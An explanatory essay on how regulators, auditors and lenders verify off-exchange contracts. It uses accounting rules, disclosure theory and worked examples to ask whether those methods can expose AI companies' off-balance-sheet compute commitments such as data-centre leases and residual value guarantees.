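# How supervisors verify off-exchange bilateral contracts, and whether the methods work for AI compute commitments

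## Contracts that no exchange records

A bilateral contract, also called an over-the-counter or off-exchange contract, is an agreement that two parties negotiate privately rather than through an exchange. Banks, manufacturers and technology companies use these contracts to fix a price in advance, pass a risk to someone else, or reserve goods and premises years before they need them. Most are ordinary business, but they concern outsiders because a company can commit to large future payments and show little or nothing of them in its accounts on the day it signs. Bank supervisors, auditors and securities regulators have therefore developed ways to check whether these contracts exist, what their terms are, and whether a company has reported all of them.

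Those methods were developed for loans and securities, but the same problem now arises with compute commitments, which are AI developers' binding promises to buy, rent or pay for computing capacity or chips in future. In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve estimated that seven technology companies had about $3 trillion in leases, purchase contracts and guarantees outside their reported debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The European Central Bank (ECB) counted $4.5 trillion at eight companies, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*.

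### What a clearing house has on file

An exchange is a marketplace for standardised contracts, such as futures, which set a price today for something to be delivered later. Once two traders have agreed a deal, a clearing house becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller. It therefore holds a record of both sides, and the terms need no interpreting because the exchange wrote them.

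The clearing house also holds a deposit from each trader, called initial margin. Every evening it revalues the contract and moves cash from the losing side to the winning side, so a loss on an exchange is paid in cash within about a day. The Federal Reserve's *Futures, Forward, and Option Contracts*, a section of its manual for inspecting the companies that own banks, gives an example in which a customer buys a $100,000 futures contract at a price of 98. The price closes the next day at 97, and $1,000 moves from the customer's margin account to the seller's.

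The clearing house also tracks open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, so if an entry is missing from one side, the totals will not match. Under a federal rule reprinted by the legal reference site FindLaw, a clearing house must report each day's records to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, by 10 a.m. on the next business day. The report covers positions, margin on deposit and cash paid or collected, down to the individual customer account. The rule exempts only positions that a trader has fully collateralised.

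When two parties contract privately, no exchange records the deal, and each party keeps its own copy. A dealer in forward contracts normally sends the other side a confirmation letter with the size, rate and delivery date, which may be the only document that passes between them. The parties tailor the terms to themselves, so there is often no public price for comparison. Usually neither side posts margin, so no cash moves while the contract loses value, and nobody adds up the total. Each party also depends on the other's ability to pay. The Federal Reserve reminded its inspectors that a number of parties had defaulted on such contracts before Congress regulated the government securities market in 1986.

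The 2008 financial crisis showed the same weakness on a far larger scale. Regulators and banks could not tell how large the private derivative positions of Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG were. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or an interest rate.) In the Bank of England article *Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, central clearing and financial stability*, Rahman lists this opacity among the reasons confidence could vanish so quickly. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed to send standardised derivatives through clearing houses and to have parties report off-exchange derivatives to central databases called trade repositories.

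In much of finance, off-exchange contracts are now recorded, though the coverage has gaps. At the end of June 2024, dealers held $727.1 trillion of off-exchange derivatives by notional amount, which is the figure the parties use to calculate their payments, not the sum at risk. For 26.2% of that amount, the counterparty was neither a clearing house nor another reporting dealer, according to the Risk.net article *Record share of OTC trades eschews interdealer, CCP channels*. The reforms concern derivatives, so they do not cover an ordinary data-centre lease or a long-term order for cloud computing.

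### The contracts

A forward contract binds one side to sell and the other to buy at a set price on a later date. In the Federal Reserve's example, a mortgage company agrees to deliver $3 million of mortgage-backed securities to a securities firm in three months at face value. Both must complete the trade unless they both agree to cancel it.

A standby contract binds only the buyer, who takes a fee and must buy at a set price if the other side chooses to sell. Mortgage lenders wanted such contracts because they could not predict how many loans a new housing estate would yield, and a forward contract would have forced them to deliver securities they might not have. Meta has a similar commitment in computing. It reported in the note *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) to its accounts for 31 March that it might have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, and less if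 the provider finds other customers for it.

In a swap, the parties exchange two streams of payments. Rahman gives the example of a manufacturer that has a variable-rate bank loan and trades its uncertain interest payments for fixed ones so that it can plan.

Three other types of contract matter more for computing than for banking. One is the take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. For example, an AI developer that reserves 10,000 chips at a cloud company for three years owes the full price even if half of them sit idle.

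A lease not yet commenced is a signed lease on an asset that is not yet available for use. Protos explains that US accounting rules put a lease on the tenant's balance sheet only once the asset is available, so a company can commit to decades of rent on a building still under construction and report no liability for it. Meta had $182.88 billion of these leases at the end of March 2026, some running for 30 years and some not due to start until 2036. The figure in its October filing was $355.7 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026).

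A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the shortfall if an asset is worth less than a stated amount at a later date. Meta gave one on the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which belongs to a joint venture between Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Meta rents the campus for an initial four years with options to extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, and certain conditions hold, it owes the venture a capped cash payment that depends on the campus's value at that time.

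The guarantee complements the short lease, which alone would leave lenders exposed to an empty building after four years. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) describes the guarantee as the detail that made lenders compete for the deal, while the debt stayed off Meta's books. The venture that owns the campus is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Meta's deal with the asset manager BlackRock for a data centre in El Paso also combines four-year leases, with four options to extend, and residual value guarantees. Such a guarantee is economically close to a standby contract, because the guarantor pays only if the value has fallen.

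### A standby contract in numbers

Suppose a bank takes a 1% fee to stand ready for six months to buy $10 million of securities at par, which means at 100% of face value. It collects $100,000 on the day it signs. What it earns or loses in the end depends on the market price P on the date when the other side must choose:

bank's result = $100,000 − $10,000,000 × (100 − P) / 100, if P is below 100

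If P is 100 or more, the other side does better by selling in the market, and the bank keeps its fee. If P is 88, the bank must pay $10 million for securities worth $8.8 million. It loses $1.2 million on the purchase, or $1.1 million after the fee.

| Market price on the day | Other side sells to | Loss on the purchase | Bank's result after the fee | In the bank's books until that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
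| 102 | the market | none | +$100,000 | fee of $100,000 |
| 99 | the bank | $100,000 | 0 | fee of $100,000 |
| 95 | the bank | $500,000 | −$400,000 | fee of $100,000 |
| 88 | the bank | $1,200,000 | −$1,100,000 | fee of $100,000 |

The last column is the same in every row. At signing, the bank's bookkeeper records $100,000 of cash and $100,000 of fee income. The bank records no other asset because it has bought nothing, and under the older accounting it recorded no debt because it had borrowed nothing. The contract also makes the bank look more profitable for as long as the price holds. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and examines many banks, explains in *Off-Balance Sheet Activities* (2019) that income from such promises raises a bank's earnings while its total assets stay the same, so its earnings ratios may improve.

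The same fall would have been hard to miss with futures. The buyer of a $10 million position pays $100,000 in margin for each one-point drop, so the clearing house would have collected the $1.2 million in instalments during the fall from 100 to 88.

A US bank could not properly keep that standby contract out of its accounts today, because the rules now require it to carry derivatives on the balance sheet at their current value, as the FDIC manual also notes. That requirement mostly does not apply to promises to buy computing capacity. These are off-balance-sheet commitments, meaning binding promises of future payment that are not yet recorded as liabilities under accounting rules. The bookkeeping for them still looks much as it does in the table, usually without the fee.

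### Four meanings of "hidden"

Press coverage of AI finance often calls these commitments "hidden." The word covers four situations, and verifying each one takes quite different work.

Calling a commitment "hidden" often means only that the company put the figure in a footnote and not among its liabilities. In December 2025 the software company Oracle reported $248 billion of lease commitments, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. Bryant (2025), in *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*, pointed out that the number was missing from the earnings press release and came out a day later in the full quarterly filing, which anyone could read. The ECB's $4.5 trillion, which Protos also calls hidden, consists largely of commitments of this kind.

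A company may also disclose a total without breaking it down. Meta reported $237.67 billion of non-cancelable commitments at the end of March 2026, a figure that combines cloud capacity with servers, data centres and consumer gadgets. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that the total had reached $454.52 billion by October. Readers can see how much Meta owes, but not to whom, at what price, or on what conditions it could get out. Companies that do publish a contract may black out the same details.

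Other contracts are known only to the parties. A company that has never sold securities to the public generally files no accounts with the US securities regulator, so there may be no footnote disclosing its contracts. Whole markets have consisted of such contracts. The *Joint Report of the Treasury-SEC-Federal Reserve Study of the Government-Related Securities Markets* (1980) found that traders could build up large forward positions in mortgage-backed securities without putting down any margin, in a market exempt from almost all federal regulation. Dealers and investors had suffered substantial losses.

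Finally, a company may describe a contract falsely, usually by means of a side agreement, an undisclosed arrangement that changes the terms of the contract shown to auditors or supervisors. A chip supplier might show its auditor a firm order for $500 million of chips while a separate letter allows the customer to return them all. The order and signature are genuine, but the customer is not obliged to keep the chips. Careful reading of the contract will reveal terms in a footnote, but not those in a side agreement.

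### What a verifier has to establish

A verifier needs to know whether a contract exists, whether the list of contracts is complete, what the terms are, and how much the contract could cost.

The existence of a listed contract is the easiest thing to verify, because the verifier can trace the entry to a document and ask the counterparty named there whether it signed.

A contract's terms take more care to check, because labels can mislead. The FDIC warns its examiners that a bank may call a credit line revocable and still be legally bound to lend, if the customer gave something in return for the line. A contract can also commit a party to less than it appears to. Meta has signed renewable energy purchase agreements that last up to 25 years but set no minimum volume, so their length doesn't show how much Meta must spend.

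A contract's cost depends on future events. The standby contract above could earn the bank $100,000 or lose it $1.1 million, and a verifier cannot tell which from the documents on file. The verifier can only calculate the payment at different prices and judge how likely each price is. For a data centre, that means estimating what the buildings would be worth if the tenant left, which is harder than looking up a bond price.

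Completeness is the hardest of the four. Suppose a company gives its auditor a list of 200 contracts but leaves off five others. The auditor could trace all 200 to signed originals, confirm each with the other party, and find no errors, yet learn nothing about the missing five, because all of these checks start from the list. A missing contract may also leave no trace in the accounts. A standby contract brings in a fee that someone may ask about, but a forward contract or a lease that has not started can go months or years without a payment in either direction.

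A company that wants to look stronger than it is also has an incentive to invent assets and omit obligations. Omitted obligations are harder to catch, because a verifier can ask to see a claimed asset but must first suspect that an unreported obligation exists. An exchange records both the buyer and the seller of each contract, which exposes an omission. Off an exchange, the verifier needs a second record created for another reason, such as the counterparty's files or a bank statement showing an unexplained receipt.

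### Who may ask, and for what

Bank supervisors have the widest access. US examiners may inspect all of a bank's books, question its staff and dictate what records it keeps. FDIC rules require banks to record their standby letters of credit (irrevocable promises to pay a third party if a customer does not) so that the total liability can be determined at all times. This is meant to make the bank responsible for having complete records before an examination begins. The Federal Reserve has also required companies that own banks to give written notice within 10 days of starting to trade forward, standby and similar contracts, in line with a joint policy statement of 1980.

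These powers apply only to the banking system. An examiner cannot require an AI developer to hand over its chip contracts, but can read whatever the developer or its landlord gave the bank when it borrowed. This may be a lot of information, since the largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, computing finance vehicles and utilities, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026).

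Securities regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the United States, work mainly through disclosure. They can require companies with publicly traded securities to file regular accounts, and their staff can ask a company about its filings. Once they open a formal investigation, they can compel the company and its counterparties to provide documents and testimony. But investigations normally follow suspicion, so this power helps least with a contract that nobody suspects.

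An auditor cannot compel anyone, but it can refuse to sign a clean opinion on the client's accounts, and a public company can hardly do without one. This leverage lets the auditor ask the client for any contract, ledger or set of board minutes. The auditor may also ask a counterparty for a confirmation, a reply sent directly to the auditor stating what the contract is, but the counterparty is usually free to ignore the request.

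A lender's rights come from bargaining. Before lending, it can insist on seeing every lease and guarantee behind a project, and refuse the loan if the borrower won't show them. Afterwards it has only the inspection and reporting rights it wrote into the loan agreement. Its interest is also narrower than a supervisor's. The lenders to Hyperion needed to know that Meta's guarantee was good, but they had much less reason to ask how many similar guarantees other companies had given to other lenders.

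## What economic theory predicts about concealed contracts

Checking a company's contracts costs money, so it matters how much the company would reveal unprompted. Economists have built several relevant models, but they had apples, insurance and derivatives in mind, and private contracts can violate some of the models' assumptions.

### Why a company might disclose everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale at no cost. Suppose the label promises at least six apples. A seller with seven could have promised at least seven and charged more, so buyers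 conclude there are exactly six. They treat a box with no label as empty. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best to state the true number.

The economic theory of unravelling, applied to obligations, predicts that investors who know a company has private contracts, but not how large they are, will assume the worst. The company with the smallest contracts publishes them to escape that assumption, then the company with the next smallest does the same, until only the most heavily committed company has no reason to disclose. A law requiring disclosure would then add nothing to a law against lying.

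Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. But if the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better.

Milgrom also pointed out that the argument relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". For a list of contracts, this means verifying that the list is complete. A seller can prove that a box holds at least six apples by opening it, but a company with few obligations wants to prove that it has at most six, and no document it could produce would show that.

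### Why silence can be safe

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In one, investors do not know whether the manager has any information to disclose. Some silent managers are hiding bad news and others have no news, so investors cannot assume the worst about all of them.

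A variant with contracts shows how much this can conceal. Suppose that a share p of companies each hold one private contract, which will cost the holder anything from zero to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The other companies hold none but cannot prove it. Investors mark down every silent company by the average cost among silent companies. A holder discloses if its contract costs less than that markdown, and otherwise keeps quiet. Writing the markdown as c, a fraction of $100 million, the two sides balance when

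c = [p × (1 − c²) / 2] / (1 − p × c)

The top line is the total cost of the undisclosed contracts, and the bottom line is the share of companies that stay silent.

| Share of companies with a contract | Markdown for silence | Share of contracts that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | 95% |
| 50% | $27 million | 73% |
| 90% | $63 million | 37% |
| 100% | $100 million | none |

The hidden contracts are always the most expensive ones, and companies with nothing to hide bear part of the cost through the markdown. Full disclosure returns only when investors are certain that every company has a contract. Dye's later model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* showed that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the company has information at all. A verifier can therefore reduce withholding by establishing that a contract exists, even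 without learning its terms.

Companies may also have an innocent reason for silence. Dye's analysis excludes proprietary information, meaning information whose release would change the company's future earnings. The price in a chip contract is plausibly proprietary, since a supplier that gave one customer a discount would not want others to ask for the same. An outsider can conclude less from silence when more companies have such reasons.

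### When checking is worth its cost

If companies won't disclose their contracts, someone else has to check them. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers a project whose return only its owner can see. An outside investor can learn the return through a costly check. Before the project starts, the two sides agree what the owner will pay at each level of return and which levels will trigger a check.

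Without a check, the payment must be a fixed sum, because if it depended on the return, the owner would always claim whichever return led to the smallest payment. The owner will ask for a check only if the payment after it, plus the cost of the check, is less than that fixed sum. Townsend shows that under the best contract of this type, checks take place only when the return falls below a cut-off. Ordinary debt works in roughly this way. The borrower owes a fixed amount, and the lender pays to inspect the books only if the borrower cannot pay it.

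Townsend then found that random checks can do better than guaranteed ones, which weakens this result. Suppose a project returns 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and the owner owes the investor 60 or 30 accordingly. In a good year, an owner who falsely reports a bad one keeps 70 if unchecked, while an honest owner keeps 40. If a check would cost a liar the whole 100, lying is profitable on average only when the chance of a check is below 3 in 7, or about 43%. The investor can therefore leave more than half of the bad-year reports unchecked and still get honest reports. Townsend noted that government agencies already time their bank audits somewhat at random.

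Lenders who follow the logic of Townsend's model investigate closely only when a borrower is in trouble, so a hidden contract can go undetected while the borrower is doing well. The model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which is reasonable for cash in a bank account but not for a search for contracts that a company has left off its list.

### How one contract weakens another

Suppose a buyer can pay at most 100 and signs a contract for 60 with each of three suppliers, who cannot see one another's contracts. The buyer can pay the first contract in full. After the second, the buyer owes 120, and if the suppliers share the money equally, each gets 50. After the third, the buyer owes 180, and each supplier gets 33.3, or 56% of its claim. The third supplier's 33.3 comes from the other two, who had no say in the third contract and may not know about it.

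*Counterparty risk externality* (Acharya and Bisin, 2014) models this spillover in an insurance market. Buyers in the model foresee the average rate of default and pay less for insurance because of it, but they cannot set a price that depends on how much the seller has already promised to others.

In their numerical example, a bad state has a 10% chance of occurring. Sellers have 10 units of wealth in that state, and each contract promises to pay one unit. A seller that defaults bears a cost for every contract it has written. If that cost is above about 0.55 per contract, nobody defaults. If it is 0.5, sellers write about 11 contracts, pay 91% of what they promised, and charge 0.30 per contract. If it is 0.01, they write about 548 contracts, pay roughly 2%, and charge 0.0067. Buyers divide the same 10 units in both cases, so the waste is the cost that sellers bear when they default.

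If everyone can see the seller's total, the price per contract falls as the total rises. A seller with 10 units of wealth then collects no more for 20 promises than for 10 and also bears the cost of default, so it stops at 10. In the general model, Acharya and Bisin prove that when all positions are visible, the market does as well as the available contracts allow. When positions are hidden and the cost of default is low enough, borrowing and default risk are at least as high as when positions are visible, and often higher.

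Visibility may have to extend beyond the buyer to the buyer's customers. A cloud company that orders chips on credit and rents them out on long contracts can pay for the chips only if its customers pay, so the right price for its credit also depends on those customers' commitments. Acharya and Bisin admit that setting such prices takes a great deal of information. They also suggest that reporting trades at the end of the day may be too late, since a counterparty needs to know what a company is about to sign.

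The insurer AIG is their example of what can go wrong. It sold credit default swaps, which are insurance against a borrower's default, to many investors, and in September 2008 each realised that its protection was worth much less than it had thought. The banks that financed the investment firm Archegos had a similar experience in 2021. Collateral helps only in part, because each counterparty usually sets it without knowing the seller's total exposure, and a seller with a strong temptation to default may not have enough to post. Pirrong (2009), in *Nirvana Is Just a Band*, doubted that an earlier version of the externality argument justified requiring derivatives to trade on exchanges and go through clearing houses.

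### Getting the parties to report each other

A central register would help if it listed every contract, but two companies that can hide a contract from their other partners can also keep it off the register. Leitner, in *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades* (2012), asks how a central body could give them an incentive to report it.

In the model, companies pair up to insure each other. Each has one dollar and a project that eventually returns R dollars. Midway, one company in the pair needs extra cash, L, to keep its project going, while the other has cash to spare and has promised to hand it over. One contract is all a company needs, and a company that breaks its promise loses its project. A cheat can instead spend its dollar at the start and sign n contracts. It then collects on all of them if it turns out to be the one in need, and defaults on all of them if it turns out to be the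 one that must pay. In the simplest case, where the contracts require no collateral, the expected results are

honest company: R

cheat: 1 + n × L / 2

With R = 2 and L = 0.5, cheating on four contracts yields 2, the same as honesty, and cheating on five yields 2.25. The central body's procedure then works like this:

1. It sets a position limit of four contracts per company.
2. When two companies meet, each reports the other's name, and the central body tells them only whether either has reached the limit.
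3. If they sign, each reports the contract. The central body counts a company's contracts from its counterparties' reports.
4. It tells each company privately whether the other side reported.

Suppose two companies sign a contract in secret to save the small cost of reporting it. The contract doesn't add to either company's count, so each can still sign four more. With five contracts, a company profits by defaulting. Each company should therefore expect the other to default, so neither will want the secret contract. Companies report their contracts to stop their partners from overcommitting.

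The limit can't be too high or too low. If it were five, cheating would be profitable even with every contract reported, so nobody would sign anything. If it were three, a secret contract would bring the total only to four, which is too few for cheating to be profitable, so the pair could safely leave it unreported. Honest companies sign one contract each, so a limit of four never restrains them. Its purpose is to leave enough room for cheating to make an unreported contract dangerous to both sides. Leitner concludes that rules can be too strict, because tight limits remove the parties' reasons to police each other.

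The central body must also keep its counts secret. If a company could see that a potential partner already had one contract, it would refuse to sign because it would suspect the partner of planning to default. The effective limit would drop to one contract, and the parties would again have no reason to report. Acharya and Bisin, by contrast, want all the information to be visible to everyone, but in their model the market receives it automatically. Trade repositories don't depend on the parties' willingness to report, because reporting is a legal duty.

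Without a central body, companies in Leitner's model have to rely on collateral. A company that cheats eventually runs out of cash to post, but honest companies also have to tie up money they would otherwise have put into their projects.

### A simple inspection game

A supervisor who cannot redesign the market can still decide how often to inspect. Let G be what a company gains by hiding a contract, p the chance of an inspection, d the chance that an inspection finds the contract, and F the penalty. For a company that cares only about the average outcome, hiding pays if

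G > p × d × F

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by hiding a contract, the chance of an inspection is 25%, the chance that an inspection finds the contract is 40%, and the penalty is $80 million. The expected penalty is $8 million, so the company hides the contract. Raising the chance of inspection to one in three brings the expected penalty to $10.7 million, so the company does better by disclosing it.

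The chance of detection matters most when inspectors check whether a company has disclosed all its contracts. An inspector who starts from the company's own list might have a 5% chance of finding an omitted contract. Even if inspection were certain, the expected penalty would then be only $4 million, and no schedule of visits would deter the company. The penalty is also limited by what the company has left to lose. A company with $20 million of its own money left cannot lose much more than that, so companies close to failure are the hardest to deter.

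The amount of hiding also depends on the inspector's incentives. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and finding a hidden contract is worth $25 million to the inspector. Because inspections can miss hidden contracts, they are worthwhile only if more than 10% of companies are hiding one. If every company were honest, the inspector would stop inspecting and companies would start hiding contracts again. In equilibrium, 10% of companies hide a contract and the inspector visits 31% of all companies. Doubling the penalty would halve the number of visits but leave hiding at 10%, while doubling the chance of detection would cut hiding to 5%. A supervisor legally required to inspect on a fixed schedule avoids this problem because it must keep inspecting even when companies are honest.

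### Predictions and weak assumptions

If Dye is right, companies should say more about a contract once outsiders have learned of it from another source, such as a supplier's accounts. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, argue that when investors discover bad news and managers then release details showing it is less bad than feared, the managers were probably withholding those details.

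Acharya and Bisin's model implies that overcommitted buyers should be more common where suppliers cannot see a buyer's total commitments, and that borrowing should fall when a market gains a shared record. Leitner expects central reporting to help most where deals are cheap and quick to make. Large compute contracts are few and slow to negotiate, which suggests that central reporting would help less, although three such contracts were enough to overcommit the buyer in the example above.

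If lenders look hard only at borrowers in trouble, as Townsend's logic suggests, most of the concealed contracts that come to light will belong to companies that failed. Companies that hid a contract and then prospered will be missing from the record, so past scandals cannot show how common concealment is.

The assumption that nobody lies is the easiest to break, because a side agreement can make a genuine contract a false statement of the deal. Leitner's result also requires that two parties cannot profit together at other people's expense. This holds in the model because a company that defaults does so on every partner. But a chip supplier that has been paid in advance, or that wants to announce a large order before it next reports results, may be happy to keep a customer's secret while the customer's lenders bear the loss.

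The models also depend on knowing how much a company can pay. The buyer in the example could pay 100, and Leitner's central body can set the right limit only after a company has shown its resources. An AI developer's ability to pay for computing capacity five years from now depends on revenue it has not yet earned and investment it has not yet raised. A supervisor with a complete register of contracts would therefore still be unsure whether three commitments of 60 were more than the developer could pay.

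## Published accounts and what they add up to

Companies with securities publicly traded in the United States have less freedom to stay silent than those in Dye's models. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting rules and numbers them by topic in its Accounting Standards Codification (ASC). The SEC enforces these rules and adds its own. Each rule covers one type of contract, so a single data-centre deal can fall under four or five rules, and part of its cost can fall outside all of them.

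### Purchase contracts

ASC 440 covers unconditional purchase obligations, which are promises to pay fixed or minimum amounts for goods or services. Take-or-pay contracts are the standard example. The buyer must describe the contract in a footnote and give the fixed amount due, in total and for each of the next five years, but only if the contract meets three conditions. It must have more than a year left. The buyer must be unable to cancel it, or able to do so only if some remote event occurs, with the supplier's permission, or at a prohibitive cost. The parties must also have negotiated it as part of financing the facilities that will supply the goods or services.

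The financing condition narrows the detailed rule a good deal. If an AI developer promises a cloud company $5 billion over five years, and the cloud company borrows against that promise to build a data centre, the rule applies. If the developer instead orders $5 billion of chips from a manufacturer whose factories are already running, the rule does not apply, although the developer owes just as much. Large companies usually report such orders anyway, partly because of the SEC's rules, but each company decides what to include and what to call it.

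A buyer's recorded liabilities may also omit a contract that has turned out badly. Under US accounting rules, a buyer with a firm order for inventory must record a loss when the market price falls below the order price. This applies to a chip company's orders for parts, but there is no general equivalent for computing capacity that the buyer plans to use itself.

### Leases that have not started

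Before a signed lease goes on the balance sheet, ASC 842 requires the tenant only to give "information" about it, and only if it creates significant rights and obligations. The rule does not require a dollar figure, but the big technology companies give one, normally the total undiscounted rent.

That total includes renewal periods only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew. The credit rating agency Moody's interprets this as a likelihood above 70% in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). (Hyperscalers are companies that run the largest cloud data centres.) US data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Many AI leases are shorter because the equipment has a useful life of only four to six years. These leases come with options to renew. A tenant that would have to buy a new set of chips before renewing can fairly argue that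 it is not reasonably certain to renew.

### Guarantees

ASC 460 requires a guarantor to disclose the maximum it could have to pay, even if the chance of paying is remote. The guarantor must generally also record the guarantee at fair value when it signs. But Moody's notes an exception for a residual value guarantee inside a tenant's own lease. The tenant records nothing for it until a payment is probable, and it pays only if it leaves and the building is then worth less than the guaranteed amount.

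The two thresholds can leave a gap. Suppose a company rents a data centre for four years at $1 billion a year, with an option to renew for another four. It guarantees that the building will be worth $8 billion at the end of the first term, but expects it to be worth $5 billion. It puts the chance of renewing at 60%.

| | Rent, years 1–4 | Rent, years 5–8 | Guarantee payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
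| If the company renews | $4 billion | $4 billion | none | $8 billion |
| If the company leaves | $4 billion | none | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Amount the accounts count | $4 billion | none | none | $4 billion |

The company leaves the later rent out of its accounts because a 60% chance of renewal is not reasonably certain, and it leaves out the guarantee payment because a 40% chance of departure is not probable. It therefore includes only $4 billion in its accounts, although it expects to pay at least $7 billion whether it renews or leaves.

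Meta followed this logic in its 2025 accounts. It disclosed guarantees on the Louisiana campus with a threshold of about $28 billion, falling over time, and recorded no liability because payment is not probable. Readers can therefore find the maximum payout, but not Meta's estimate of what the buildings would sell for if it left. Moody's argues that investors need to see changes in the expected payout even while the company is unlikely to leave, and says it may add to its own measure of a company's debt where the reported liability looks too low.

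### Vehicles that someone else owns

ASC 810 sets out when a company must consolidate a special-purpose vehicle, which means adding all the vehicle's assets and debts to its own accounts. For most such vehicles, the company must do so if it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains. A guarantee can expose a technology company to the losses while the investment firm that runs the venture keeps the power. The technology company then reports its involvement and its maximum exposure to loss, but leaves out the vehicle's debt. For example, Alphabet reported $43.8 billion of credit backstops for data-centre vehicles, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

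The rule is based on a company's contractual obligations, but the company may support a vehicle beyond them because a collapse would damage its own standing with lenders. Banks did this in the last credit crisis. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, recalls that Citigroup announced in December 2007 that it would take back $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles it had created, to prevent rating downgrades and fire sales. Readers would not have learned of this risk from a footnote giving the bank's maximum contractual exposure.

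### The supplier's side of the contract

Under ASC 606, suppliers must report their remaining performance obligations (the value of what they have yet to deliver under signed sales contracts) and when they expect to earn the money. This helps most when the buyer publishes no accounts, because a private AI developer's commitment to a listed cloud company is included in the cloud company's total.

The number is calculated more strictly than the figures in press releases. If a customer can cancel after two years without a substantial penalty, the supplier should count only two years, even if both sides announced a ten-year partnership. Suppliers may also leave out contracts that were to last a year or less, and some fees that depend on usage.

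Companies don't have to name their customers in their published accounts. The accounting rule ASC 280 requires a company to disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not who the customer is. The rule covers only revenue already earned, so a developer that has signed for $50 billion of capacity starting in 2028 might not appear in this disclosure at all in 2026.

A supplier should count a contract only if it will probably collect the money, which is harder to judge when the supplier has financed the customer. The ECB warned that such deals inflate the expected revenues of chipmakers and cloud providers, because the demand they report depends partly on their own financing decisions. In a speech quoted by Richter (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, put the large companies' cumulative equity investments in AI developers and cloud start-ups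 at over $100 billion.

### The table the SEC dropped

Until 2021, every large company's annual report had to contain a table of contractual obligations, with rows for debt, leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities. The columns showed payments due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years, and after five years. The purchase row covered more than ASC 440 does, because it included any binding agreement that fixed the significant terms, even if no one had used the agreement to finance a factory.

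In November 2020 the SEC abolished the contractual obligations table, reasoning that most of its figures already appeared elsewhere in the accounts. That reasoning applied better to the debt row than to the purchases row. Companies must now describe their material cash requirements in the management's discussion, a narrative section of the annual report, but they have wide discretion over how they do it.

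*Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, compares how four companies used that discretion. Amazon still reports its commitments year by year, so a reader can see that nearly 60% of its $650 billion falls due after 2030. Microsoft gives one figure for the coming financial year and another for everything after it. Meta said in its June 2026 accounts that it owed $349.31 billion, of which $53.52 billion fell due in the rest of 2026 and $81.65 billion in 2027. Readers can't tell from these figures how the remaining $214 billion is spread over later years.

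Alphabet gave two totals in the same filing. One was $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, of which $200.7 billion was short-term. The other was $707.0 billion, mostly for long-term supply agreements. MBI Deep Dives suspects that open purchase orders for equipment make up much of the $104 billion difference, but Alphabet provides no reconciliation. The old table would have shown a single row with a single definition.

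### Contracts with the prices blacked out

Readers can see the text of some contracts, not just the totals, because the SEC requires companies to file material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. A contract made in the ordinary course generally needs filing only in special cases, such as when the company's business depends substantially on it.

Whether a company has to file a contract therefore depends on the size of the company as well as the size of the contract. A $10 billion cloud agreement might be ordinary business for Microsoft but the main source of income for a small data-centre operator, which would then have to file it. A large company's contracts may be easier to find in the filings of its smaller partners.

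Since 2019 companies have been able to redact a filed contract without asking the SEC first. They may cut terms that are not material to investors and that they treat as private. They must mark each cut, and SEC staff can demand the full text and object to the cuts. In a compute contract, the terms most likely to be cut are the price per chip, the delivery schedule and the cancellation fee, which a verifier would need to calculate the cost. Without those terms, a filed contract is still good evidence that the contract exists and of who signed it.

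### Foreign companies and banks

International accounting standards, used by listed companies in Europe and many other places, also keep a lease off the balance sheet until it starts. But they call for tenants to disclose, where readers need it, possible payments from renewal options, residual value guarantees and leases that have not begun. In the example above, that should bring the missing $3 billion or $4 billion into the footnotes. The international rules also require a company to record a loss once the unavoidable cost of a contract exceeds its expected benefit, so a take-or-pay contract for unwanted computing capacity would become a liability sooner than in the United States. Their disclosure rules for ordinary purchase commitments are less extensive than the American ones and mainly cover orders for property and equipment.

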